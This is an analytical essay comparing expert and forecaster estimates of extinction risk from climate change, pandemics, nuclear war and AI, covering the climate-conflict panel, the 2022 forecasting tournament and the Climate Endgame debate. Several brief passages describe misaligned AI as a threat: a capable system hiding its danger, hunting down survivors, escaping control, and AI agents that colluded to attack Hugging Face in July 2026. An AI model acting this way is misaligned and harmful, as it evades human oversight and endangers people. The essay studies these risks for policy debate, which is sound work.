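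The 11 experts had read the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent findings would be. If the studies focus too heavily on Africa, the experts' judgements will too. Two members of the panel, Cullen Hendrix and John O'Loughlin, acknowledged in New Security Beat's *In Search of Consensus on Climate-Conflict Links* that the panel notably lacked people from the Global South.

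### Why 5% and 26% do not make a fivefold rise

The panel also considered future warming, assuming that societies stayed as rich and as well governed as they are now. On average, the experts gave a 13% probability that about 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels would substantially increase conflict risk, and a 26% probability for about 4°C. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%.

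Hendrix and O'Loughlin wrote in New Security Beat that the risk of climate-related conflict would increase fivefold with four degrees of warming. Hendrix repeated the claim in *Finding Consensus on Climate-Conflict Links*. The fivefold figure appears to come from dividing 26% by 5%, but the 5% is a share of past conflicts and the 26% is the probability of a substantial rise in risk above today's level.

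Suppose that rain badly delayed 5% of a railway's trains last year, and that engineers see a 26% chance that a wetter climate will make the service substantially worse. The 26% is the probability of a substantial decline, so it doesn't imply that five times as many trains will be late. If the service does get worse, the number of late trains might double or rise tenfold. The panel's answers likewise support a weaker claim, that further warming will probably increase the risk of conflict and that 4°C would be more dangerous than 2°C.

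Hendrix and O'Loughlin also described 4°C as the path the world was on, which is out of date. According to Ord's *The Precipice Revisited*, by February 2024 emissions were heading somewhere between the lower two of the four standard scenarios, so the panel's estimate for 2°C is more relevant.

These percentages apply only to organised conflict within countries. Mach and colleagues limited the panel to such conflict because violence on different scales has different causes. The experts did not assess war between states, so using the 26% in an estimate of great-power war would go beyond their judgements.

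### Hulme's objection

The geographer Mike Hulme, who had helped write Selby and colleagues' critique of the Syrian drought argument, welcomed the panel's method but found a flaw in its question. In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, he points out that the experts judged the effect of climate in general, including droughts and El Niño events that would have happened without any greenhouse gas emissions. "Attribution slippage" is his term for moving from a finding about climate to a conclusion about human-caused climate change.

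Hulme's objection is right for the historical estimates. If climate substantially raised the risk in 5% of past conflicts, human-caused warming may account for most of that effect or hardly any of it. The objection is weaker for the future scenarios, because the panel compared a warmer world with today's climate and kept societies the same, so any increase in risk would have to come from the additional warming.

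He concludes that economic development, less inequality and more stable institutions would prevent more conflict than cutting emissions would. The panel's ranking of causes supports this conclusion, although preventing conflict is only one of many reasons to cut emissions. For past conflicts, the experts estimated a 67% chance that substantial investment in preventing conflict could reduce the climate-related part of the risk. For a world 4°C warmer, their estimate was 57%.

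### The 2022 tournament and other estimates of extinction risk

The most systematic estimates of extinction risk come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023), the participants were 32 AI experts, 48 experts on other risks and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing, and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive.

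Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, scoring well if those predictions were accurate. The method is meant to make participants think hard about the question itself, since that should help them predict a thoughtful group's answer. But it also rewards them for knowing the group. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, notes that superforecasters scored higher mainly by predicting one another's answers, and that many of them have discussed forecasts together for years.

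The table also includes Ord's personal estimates and two surveys of AI researchers. The rows for the tournament's specialists show experts' estimates for their own fields, such as AI experts on AI and nuclear experts on nuclear war.

| Date | Group | Question | AI | Engineered pandemics | Natural pandemics | Nuclear war | Climate change | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ord (one person) | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 16.7% |
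| 2022 | Tournament specialists (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.55% | – | 6% |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.074% | – | 1% |
| 2023 | AI researchers (median) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power, at any time | 5% | – | – | – | – | – |
| February 2024 | Ord (one person) | Change in existential risk since 2020 | No clear direction | No clear direction | No clear direction | Up | Down | – |
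| December 2024 | AI researchers (median) | Same as in 2023 | 10% | – | – | – | – | – |

Hadshar gives the superforecasters' figures and the AI experts' 3%, and Mandel gives the nuclear experts' 0.55%. The biology experts' figures come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the specialists' total comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

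Forecasters could update their answers only until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament's AI forecasts therefore predate the systems that now cause most of the concern.

### Reading the table

Ord's estimates look much higher than the others partly because they cover every kind of existential catastrophe and a period about 20 years longer. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* compares his total of about 16% with the superforecasters' 1% as if both were estimates of extinction.

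The estimates for single causes do not have to add up to the total. If three forecasters each see a 3% risk of extinction, one entirely from AI, one from nuclear war and one from pandemics, their median total is 3%, but their median for each cause is zero. The superforecasters' figures for AI, pandemics and nuclear war add up to less than 0.5%, while their total is 1%.

For this comparison, the most useful results may be the superforecasters' estimates of smaller disasters. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, and AI a 2.1% chance. So they thought AI half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a global catastrophe, but about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing one median by the other gives a rough idea of how often they expected such a catastrophe to end in extinction:

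- AI: 0.38 / 2.13, or about one in six
- nuclear weapons: 0.074 / 4, or about one in 54
- engineered pathogens: 0.01 / 0.8, or one in 80
- natural pathogens: 0.0018 / 1, or about one in 560

Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI stands out because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. The superforecasters' low ratio for engineered pathogens fits the view that even a designed disease would probably leave survivors. Biology experts were less reassured, and put extinction from engineered pathogens at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. (The organisers asked about these pathogens only in a short survey after the tournament, because their funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas.)

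In his 2024 talk Ord gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none had changed by that much. He lowered his estimate for climate change because the highest emissions scenario no longer looks possible and because the IPCC had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The first change came partly from action on emissions, while the second only showed that the risk had always been lower than thought. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the likely end of limits on American and Russian arsenals, and a collapse in funding for work on arms control.

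### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers' median estimate doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. The research group AI Impacts ran both surveys and published the second in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Some researchers gave very high figures, which raised the second survey's average to 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers in that survey gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

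Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried researchers are overall. Of the respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. If only 35% of all researchers held this view but were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 52% of respondents. The survey could also understate the worry, since it probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

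Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. Portfolio says the survey's organisers could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Estimates of extinction risk may depend just as much on wording.

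Some individuals are even more worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). The tournament's AI experts gave 1.1% for the whole period to 2050. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). These statements attract attention because they are alarming, so they are a poor guide to what most experts think.

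A newer survey found that more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). We can infer little from this about how likely they think extinction is, because someone who puts the chance at 1% could favour slowing down as reasonably as someone who puts it at 25%.

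### Why specialists and superforecasters disagree

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying it, which would raise the specialists' estimates even if their knowledge did not. Superforecasters, by contrast, usually predict that nothing dramatic will happen, because they start from how often similar things happened before, a method that has served them well on short-range questions. AI has no close precedents, and Mandel thinks this is why estimates vary so widely.

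The superforecasters and AI experts also expected AI to develop at different speeds, but this explains only part of the gap between their extinction forecasts. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as much, arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the gap shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold. When the question ran to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, which suggests that the groups disagreed more about whether AGI would cause extinction within a few decades than about whether it ever would.

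The rest of the gap comes from arguments about misaligned AI. Hadshar reports that these are mainly about whether such an AI could kill people in remote places and whether anyone would give it control of critical systems.

### Why discussion barely moved them

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. In principle, it should not take much evidence to close the gap. Doctors often get a test result that is eight times as likely if a patient has a disease as if they don't. Equally strong evidence that extinction is coming should raise an estimate of 0.38% to about 3%.

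Superforecasters and AI experts interpret the same evidence differently. A superforecaster may see an AI system's misbehaviour as an ordinary fault that engineers will fix, while an AI expert may see it as an early sign of losing control. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when they won't be proved wrong in their lifetime. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

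This explanation also fits sceptics, who could keep their views without fear of correction too, so it doesn't show which side was wrong. In a follow-up in spring 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI discussed their differences, but again most of the gap remained.

### Their record on AI progress

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists had given 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened,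 and specialists gave 24.6%.

This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, but their own answers suggest a limit. When they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate rose to only about 1%. If AGI arrived by 2030, it would have 70 years to cause extinction before 2100, so an estimate nearer the 3% they gave for 2200 might be more consistent. Even 3% is well below Ord's 10%. To close the remaining gap, the superforecasters would have to change their minds about what happens after AGI arrives, and AI's success at mathematics has little bearing on that.

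Over all 38 questions, specialists were about as accurate as the other group, and both groups expected clean hydrogen to become cheaper than it did. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how high they thought the long-run risks were. Trusting whoever has been most accurate so far therefore does not yet settle the dispute.

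### Forecasts about AI and biological weapons

Forecasts about AI and biology have been wrong in both directions. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 2025) asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in virus experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

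Experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing the models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake, overestimating how well novices with AI would do in a laboratory trial of tasks similar to making a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the trial's results from 77 people. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, at 16%. After learning the result, forecasters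 lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That starting figure of 0.3% is lower than the first survey's forecasts implied. Experts in that survey put the risk at about 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, which it had already done by the time of the second survey. The two surveys did not have all the same participants, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have made the figure higher. Experts' predictions of how an event would change their estimates may therefore be a poor guide to their estimates after it happens.

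These forecasts also concern events far smaller than extinction. In its first two years, Covid-19 killed about 150 times as many people as the outbreak in the forecasting question.

### How far to trust the numbers

Very small probabilities are almost impossible to check. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 100 unrelated events, and none of them happens. The chance of that result is 90% if the forecaster is right, but still 37% if the true probability of each event is 1%. Showing at the usual 95% level that the true probability is below 1% would take about 300 such events, with none happening. Nobody has a record like that for anything resembling extinction, so past accuracy cannot show whether the superforecasters' 0.01% or the biology experts' 1% for engineered pathogens is closer to the truth.

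The order of the risks deserves more confidence than the figures. Ord, the specialists and the superforecasters all considered AI the most likely of these causes. Ord and the specialists put engineered pandemics ahead of nuclear war, but the superforecasters reversed that order, so the ranking below AI is uncertain. Where they agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them had read the same books and papers.

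In July 2023, users of the forecasting website Metaculus answered separate questions about what would cause a global catastrophe if one occurred. According to Mandel, they gave AI a 41% chance, nuclear war 33%, biotechnology 27%, climate change or geoengineering 5% and nanotechnology 3%. These add up to 109%, so the forecasts are inconsistent unless some catastrophes would have more than one cause.

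The climate panel did not ask about extinction, and none of the extinction estimates separates wars that climate change or a pandemic helped to start. The figures for nuclear war cover wars with any cause, including false alarms, so estimating the share due to climate change or pandemics requires other evidence.

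## Comparing the indirect risks with the direct ones

Climate change, natural pandemics, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI differ in how they could lead to extinction and in how likely people think that is.

| | Climate change | Natural pandemics | Engineered pandemics | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needed before extinction | Six if it acts through great-power war; otherwise, warming that leaves nowhere to live | Six if they act through war; otherwise, a disease that reaches and kills nearly everyone | Three: someone makes the pathogen, it gets out, and it kills nearly everyone | Five, from building a highly capable system to the death of everyone |
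| Does an adversary adapt to defences? | No, except in a war that follows | No; pathogens evolve but do not plan | The pathogen does not plan, but an attacker might | Yes, if the system is capable enough |
| Are isolated survivors likely? | Yes | Yes | Probably, though less so with mirror bacteria | Unclear |
| Speed | Decades for warming, hours or days for a nuclear war | Weeks to years | Weeks to years | Unknown, perhaps days or generations |
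| Warning | Decades | Days or weeks after the first cases | Perhaps none before the first cases | Incidents with weaker systems, though a capable one might hide |
| Main evidence | Climate physics; many studies of fighting within states but few of war between them | Past epidemics and the long survival of the species | Biology reviews, past weapons programmes and a laboratory trial | Tests, incidents and theoretical argument |

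A threat with fewer steps is not necessarily more likely to cause extinction, because each step may be harder.

The evidence is thinnest for the threats that worry researchers most. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens. They also found little data or rigorous modelling on AI risks.

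### A pathogen does not plan

An engineered pathogen and a misaligned AI might both kill most people, but only the AI could deliberately seek out the last survivors. A pathogen spreads wherever it can reach hosts. It may evolve to get past a vaccine, but evolution does not direct it towards people on an island that has closed its borders. A respirator that stops the pathogen today will probably still stop it next month.

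Suppose, with invented numbers, that people build 100 refuges, each with a one in ten chance of keeping a disease out. If the refuges succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^100, about one in 38,000. Then suppose a capable AI tries to destroy the refuges, and there is an even chance it has a method that works against all of them. The chance that they all fail is then at least one half, no matter how many refuges people build.

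The contrast may be less sharp in practice. A disease with a long incubation period could enter every refuge before anyone closed the doors. A human attacker can respond to a vaccine by releasing a second pathogen, although police can arrest him and he may fall ill himself. No existing AI has the machines it would need to hunt for survivors. Developers can also switch off an AI while they still control it, which is not possible with an epidemic.

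This difference affects when defences have to work. For pandemics, Willis and colleagues list measures for every stage, including faster development of vaccines and drugs once a disease is spreading. For AI, they marked response and recovery "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. Most of their proposals for AI apply earlier: safe design, human oversight of risky decisions, and the ability to modify a system or restore an earlier version.

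### A worked calculation

The contribution that climate change makes to extinction risk through great-power war is the product of three numbers:

contribution = chance of war × relative increase due to climate change × extinction risk that a war adds

Every input in this table is illustrative.

| Illustrative input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of great-power war this century, without the climate effect | 30% | 30% |
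| Relative increase due to climate change | 5% | 50% |
| Resulting increase in the chance of war | 1.5 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| Extinction risk that a war adds | 3 percentage points: 1 directly, 2 through weapons and AI races | 10 percentage points |
| **Contribution of climate change** | **4.5 in 10,000** | **150 in 10,000** |

Ord estimates the risk over the next 100 years at 1,000 in 10,000 for misaligned AI and about 330 in 10,000 for engineered pandemics. In the low case, the risk from AI is more than 200 times as large as the risk from climate change acting through war, and the risk from engineered pandemics is about 74 times as large. In the high case, the risk from climate change acting through war is about a seventh of the risk from AI and almost half of the risk from engineered pandemics.

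Ord's figures include catastrophes that leave survivors. If extinction made up only a fifth of his AI risk, it would be 200 in 10,000, not far above the high case. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated extinction alone, and gave 38 in 10,000 for AI and 1 in 10,000 for engineered pathogens. The low case exceeds their figure for pathogens, but the two rest on incompatible assumptions. A 30% chance of a war that adds three percentage points to the risk amounts to 90 in 10,000, nearly all of the 1% that superforecasters gave for extinction from every cause. Someone who accepts their estimates should also assume that a war adds much less.

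Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the result, so the most important input is the one with the widest range of defensible values. Moving from the low case to the high case multiplies the effect of climate on war by ten, but multiplies the danger of the war by only 3.3. Starting from the low case, raising only the effect on war gives a contribution of 45 in 10,000, and raising only the danger of the war gives 15 in 10,000. The chance of war is also very uncertain. Willis and colleagues report estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. But raising the chance of war from 30% to 100% would multiply the result by only 3.3, and climate change could not increase the chance of a war that was already certain.

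The effect of climate change on great-power war therefore matters most in this example, and nobody has measured it. The nearest evidence is Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's projection of 4.9% to 9.8% more group conflict by 2050, mostly within countries. If climate change affects conflict between great powers to the same degree, the low case is much closer to the truth than the high one. The effect on great powers may well be smaller, since they are richer and have more to lose.

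It is uncertain even whether natural pandemics raise or lower the risk of extinction through war. If Posen is right that disease makes governments too pessimistic to fight, pandemics lower it while they last.

The indirect and direct risks also overlap. In the low case, two of the three percentage points that a war adds come from weapons and AI races, so an engineered pathogen or a misaligned AI would cause the deaths. Ord's figures for those threats should already include such deaths. Only the other 1.5 in 10,000 would add to his figures.

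### The case that climate change is more than a risk factor

Ord also puts the direct existential risk from climate change at 10 in 10,000, more than twice the low case above, although he has since lowered that estimate. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue that researchers know too little about extreme warming to rule it out as a cause of extinction. They give four reasons for concern:

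- Climate change played a part in the collapse of past societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
- It could trigger other catastrophes, such as international conflict or new epidemics.
- It could put food supplies, economies and governments in many countries under strain at once, so that failures spread from one to another.
- It could leave humanity unable to recover from a different disaster, such as a nuclear war. They call this a latent risk, because it does little harm until the other disaster happens.

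Of these, only the mass extinctions point to a way warming could kill everyone by itself. Kemp and colleagues define an extinction threat as any plausible and significant contributor to total extinction risk, so a risk factor that acts only through war can qualify. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to define "extinction threat".

The mass extinctions are weaker evidence that climate change could wipe out humans than they seem. Each eliminated more than three-quarters of species, according to *Extinction of the human species*, but the most severe one combined warming with ocean acidification, oxygen loss in the seas and releases of gas. Some of these stresses built up over thousands of years. People also live in almost every climate on Earth, unlike most of the species that disappeared. Kemp and colleagues reply that carbon is now entering the air at a geologically unprecedented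 rate, and that by 2100 it may pass thresholds that set off earlier extinctions. Passing such a threshold could start a very long disaster, but humans would not necessarily be among the species lost.

### How hot the planet could become

Kemp and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the world was on track for 2.1–3.9°C of warming by 2100. They define extreme climate change as 3°C or more. One of three published responses, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022), gives 2.1–3.5°C as a more plausible range even for fairly high emissions. Willis and colleagues put the chance of more than 4°C below 1%.

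These ranges don't establish how hot the planet could eventually become. Warming will continue after 2100 if emissions do, and thawing permafrost or burning forests could add more greenhouse gases. No one knows exactly how strongly the climate reacts to these gases, either. The IPCC's best estimate is that each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes 3°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% chance that the true figure is above 4.5°C, which looks high because the IPCC's 90% range ends at 5°C.

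The most alarming specific mechanism is the loss of stratocumulus clouds, the low, flat clouds that cover large parts of the subtropical oceans and reflect sunlight. In a 2019 simulation by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, these clouds broke up when carbon dioxide reached about 1,300 parts per million, which warmed the planet by a further 8°C. The concentration today is around 430 and rising by about three a year. At that rate it would take almost 300 years to reach 1,300, though much higher emissions could bring it close to that level by the end of this century.

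By a rough calculation, such a world would be about 15°C hotter than in pre-industrial times. Raising carbon dioxide from the pre-industrial 280 parts per million to 1,300 takes 2.2 doublings, which at 3°C each adds 6.6°C, and losing the clouds would add the rest. Most of the tropics would probably become deadly for anyone outdoors in the hot season, and farming as people know it would end in much of the world. But Ord found that substantial parts of the Earth would stay habitable at this level of warming, so even this mechanism alone would probably leave survivors.

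A runaway greenhouse effect would be a direct extinction threat. Heat would evaporate water, and the vapour would trap more heat, until the oceans were gone. Kemp and colleagues cite a 2016 simulation by Max Popp, Hauke Schmidt and Jochem Marotzke of a less extreme version, in which enough carbon dioxide pushed average sea temperatures above 57°C. The simulated planet had no continents, however, and the Earth's past is reassuring. About 50 million years ago the planet was more than 10°C hotter than before industrialisation, and carbon dioxide was probably above 1,000 parts per million. The oceans did not boil away, and mammals flourished, including early primates. Those animals had much longer to adapt than people would now, but the speed of warming matters more for harvests and ecosystems than for whether a runaway effect begins.

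### Uninhabitable regions and a habitable planet

Much less warming could still force huge numbers of people to move. Today only 0.8% of the land, home to about 30 million people, has an average annual temperature above 29°C. Kemp and colleagues project that around 2 billion people will live in such places by 2070. They also cite a study of the four largest maize-producing regions, in which the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that sea-level rise, crop failures and extreme heat would make regions uninhabitable and displace many people.

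These projections cover only some regions of the planet. An average of 29°C is very hot but not always fatal, and people already live at similar temperatures in Khartoum. The figure of 2 billion also depends on high emissions and rapid population growth, and assumes that few people leave. Burgess and colleagues consider the emissions scenario behind it implausible because it has the world still relying heavily on coal in 2100 with no climate policy.

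Climate damage could kill a very large number of people without coming close to killing everyone. Even if warming ruined nine-tenths of today's cropland and no new farmland opened up further north, the remaining tenth could still feed hundreds of millions of people.

### Whether researchers neglect the worst cases

Kemp and colleagues found little research on extreme outcomes. They cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 (9%) covered extreme effects or failures that spread across society. Burgess and colleagues reply that the highest-emissions scenarios account for about half of the scenario mentions in the relevant parts of recent IPCC reports. The two findings are compatible, because researchers can assume extreme warming and then study only its effect on wheat.

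Specialists in global catastrophes do pay attention to climate change. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, found that climate change is the second most common topic, close behind AI, in publications that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. But the whole field produces only about 150 publications a year, and many of them mention these risks only in passing.

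Kelman (2022), in *Connecting disciplines and decades*, objected that disaster researchers had studied unlikely extremes long before 1988, when Kemp and colleagues begin their account. Their *Reply to Kelman* (2022) answered that few of the older works consider human extinction as an outcome. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but a lack of studies is not evidence that extinction is likely.

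Burgess and colleagues also argue that economic forecasts are far from apocalyptic. They cite estimates that warming of 2.1–3.5°C would reduce world output in 2100 by about 2% to 15%, by which time income per person would have more than doubled in most countries. In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues call reliance on such estimates poor risk management. They are right that economic models are of little use for predicting a breakdown of trade or government, but that weakness is not evidence for a catastrophic forecast.

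The same reply divides climate risk into five layers: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. Kemp and colleagues calculate that if each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the layers are independent, the chance of catastrophe is still about 5% (1 − 0.99^5). The 99% is an assumption, and the calculation treats a failure in any one layer as enough to cause catastrophe. High emissions, however, become catastrophic only through their consequences. If disaster required all five layers to fail independently, the chance would be 0.01^5, or one in 10 billion. The true chance must lie between these extremes, and both figures are for a catastrophe, which most people might survive.

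Critics also worry about how people would respond to such warnings. Burgess and colleagues point to exaggerated fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which helped to justify forced sterilisation. *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* (Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga, 2022) warns that talk of an endgame could cause hopelessness and inaction. These are reasons to be careful in public statements, but they are not evidence about the size of the risk.

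Latent risk is the most important point Kemp and colleagues add to the argument about war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a nuclear war that leaves survivors, and a 1% chance that the survivors of such a war never rebuild. If a hotter climate and poorer soils raise that 1% to 2%, climate change adds 10 in 10,000 to existential risk without making the war any more likely. This is more than twice the contribution in the low case, although the added risk is of unrecoverable collapse rather than extinction.

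### Whether vulnerability matters more than the final blow

A broader criticism is that a list of threats, each with its own probability, misrepresents how disasters happen. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, adapt a formula from disaster research:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, such as badly built houses, and exposure is the contact between the two, such as a city on a fault line. Liu and colleagues argue that a hazard able to destroy humanity by itself is sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary. A series of minor shocks might be enough if the world depends on a few staple crops, the same flawed computer chips, or nuclear forces that are ready to launch on a false warning.

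*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to the world economy and its institutions, treating them as a single system in which a small disruption in one part can spread and grow. *What could go wrong?* describes a United Nations report in which Stauffer and colleagues try to identify the hazards most likely to escalate this way.

The formula gives the hazard and vulnerability equal weight. If a hazard has a 1% chance of occurring and a 10% chance of destroying a vulnerable society, the risk is 0.1%, and halving either number halves the risk. In practice, the more important one is whichever people can reduce more easily. For volcanic eruptions, that is vulnerability, because people can store food but cannot prevent an eruption.

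The argument is convincing for the collapse of civilisation. Modern cities depend on electricity, transport and imported food, and a failure of any of these could kill far more people than the shock that caused it. It is much weaker for extinction. The connections that make a city fragile hardly matter to farmers or fishing communities who can live without them. To kill everyone, a disaster has to reach those people too, so the nature of the final blow becomes more important as fewer survivors remain. *Extinction of the human species* also takes interacting stresses seriously but concludes that extinction remains a very high bar, even for several threats in combination. (Liu and colleagues are concerned with every permanent loss of humanity's potential, so their claim does not depend on extinction.)

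They accept that some hazards are so extreme that vulnerability is almost irrelevant, such as a physics experiment that makes the Earth uninhabitable. An AI that already controlled the world would be similar. Before it gained control, though, vulnerability would matter a great deal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could work together because OpenAI had failed to keep them apart, a weakness that a developer can repair.

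The criticism also exposes a problem with dividing the total risk among its causes. Suppose a drought helps start a war, the war leads a government to deploy an AI without testing it, and the AI kills everyone. Preventing the drought, the war or the deployment would have prevented the extinction, so each could be held responsible for 100% of it. Ord's measure of a risk factor avoids this problem because it does not divide up the total.

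### Why the smaller risk may still deserve priority

Even if climate change adds only a few chances in 10,000 to the risk of extinction, that alone is not a reason for governments to do less about it. Most of the harm from climate change and natural pandemics comes from disasters that humanity survives. Covid-19, for example, killed millions of people but posed almost no risk of extinction.

How to weigh such deaths against extinction depends partly on ethics. With a population of 8 billion, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 saves 800,000 lives on average. A programme certain to save a million people from heat or disease would do more for people alive today. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might live in the future would probably choose to reduce the extinction risk, because extinction would also prevent those lives.

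A smaller risk can be a better use of money if it is cheaper to reduce. Suppose the same budget could either halve the 4.5 in 10,000 from the low case or reduce Ord's figure for AI by a thousandth. The first option would lower extinction risk by 2.25 in 10,000, and the second by 1 in 10,000. In reality, the indirect risk may be harder to reduce for the same money, since cutting emissions is an expensive way to prevent a great-power war. In the low case, a crisis hotline that reduced the chance of war by a twentieth would lower extinction risk by the same 4.5 in 10,000 at a tiny fraction of the cost. The strongest reasons to cut emissions are the other harms it would prevent.

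Existing spending matters too, because the first million dollars spent on a problem often achieves more than the thousandth. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Governments and companies spend more than $1 trillion a year on climate change. An extra dollar may therefore do more to reduce the risks from AI or engineered pathogens than those from climate change, if there are good projects to fund.

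People know much more about how to reduce some risks than others. Cutting emissions slows warming, and vaccines prevent deaths. But nobody can be sure that a given piece of AI safety research will make a future system safer, and some of it might help developers build dangerous systems sooner. Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans where the evidence supports them and research where it does not. Waiting is also risky, because a capable AI or an engineered pathogen might arrive before the research is finished.

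Cremer and Kemp object to letting a small group of specialists settle these questions with one method, which they call flawed and risky to rely on. They want a wider range of approaches and more democratic deliberation. Public debate can help decide how much present harm people will accept to reduce a small chance of extinction, though it cannot establish how likely an AI is to escape control.
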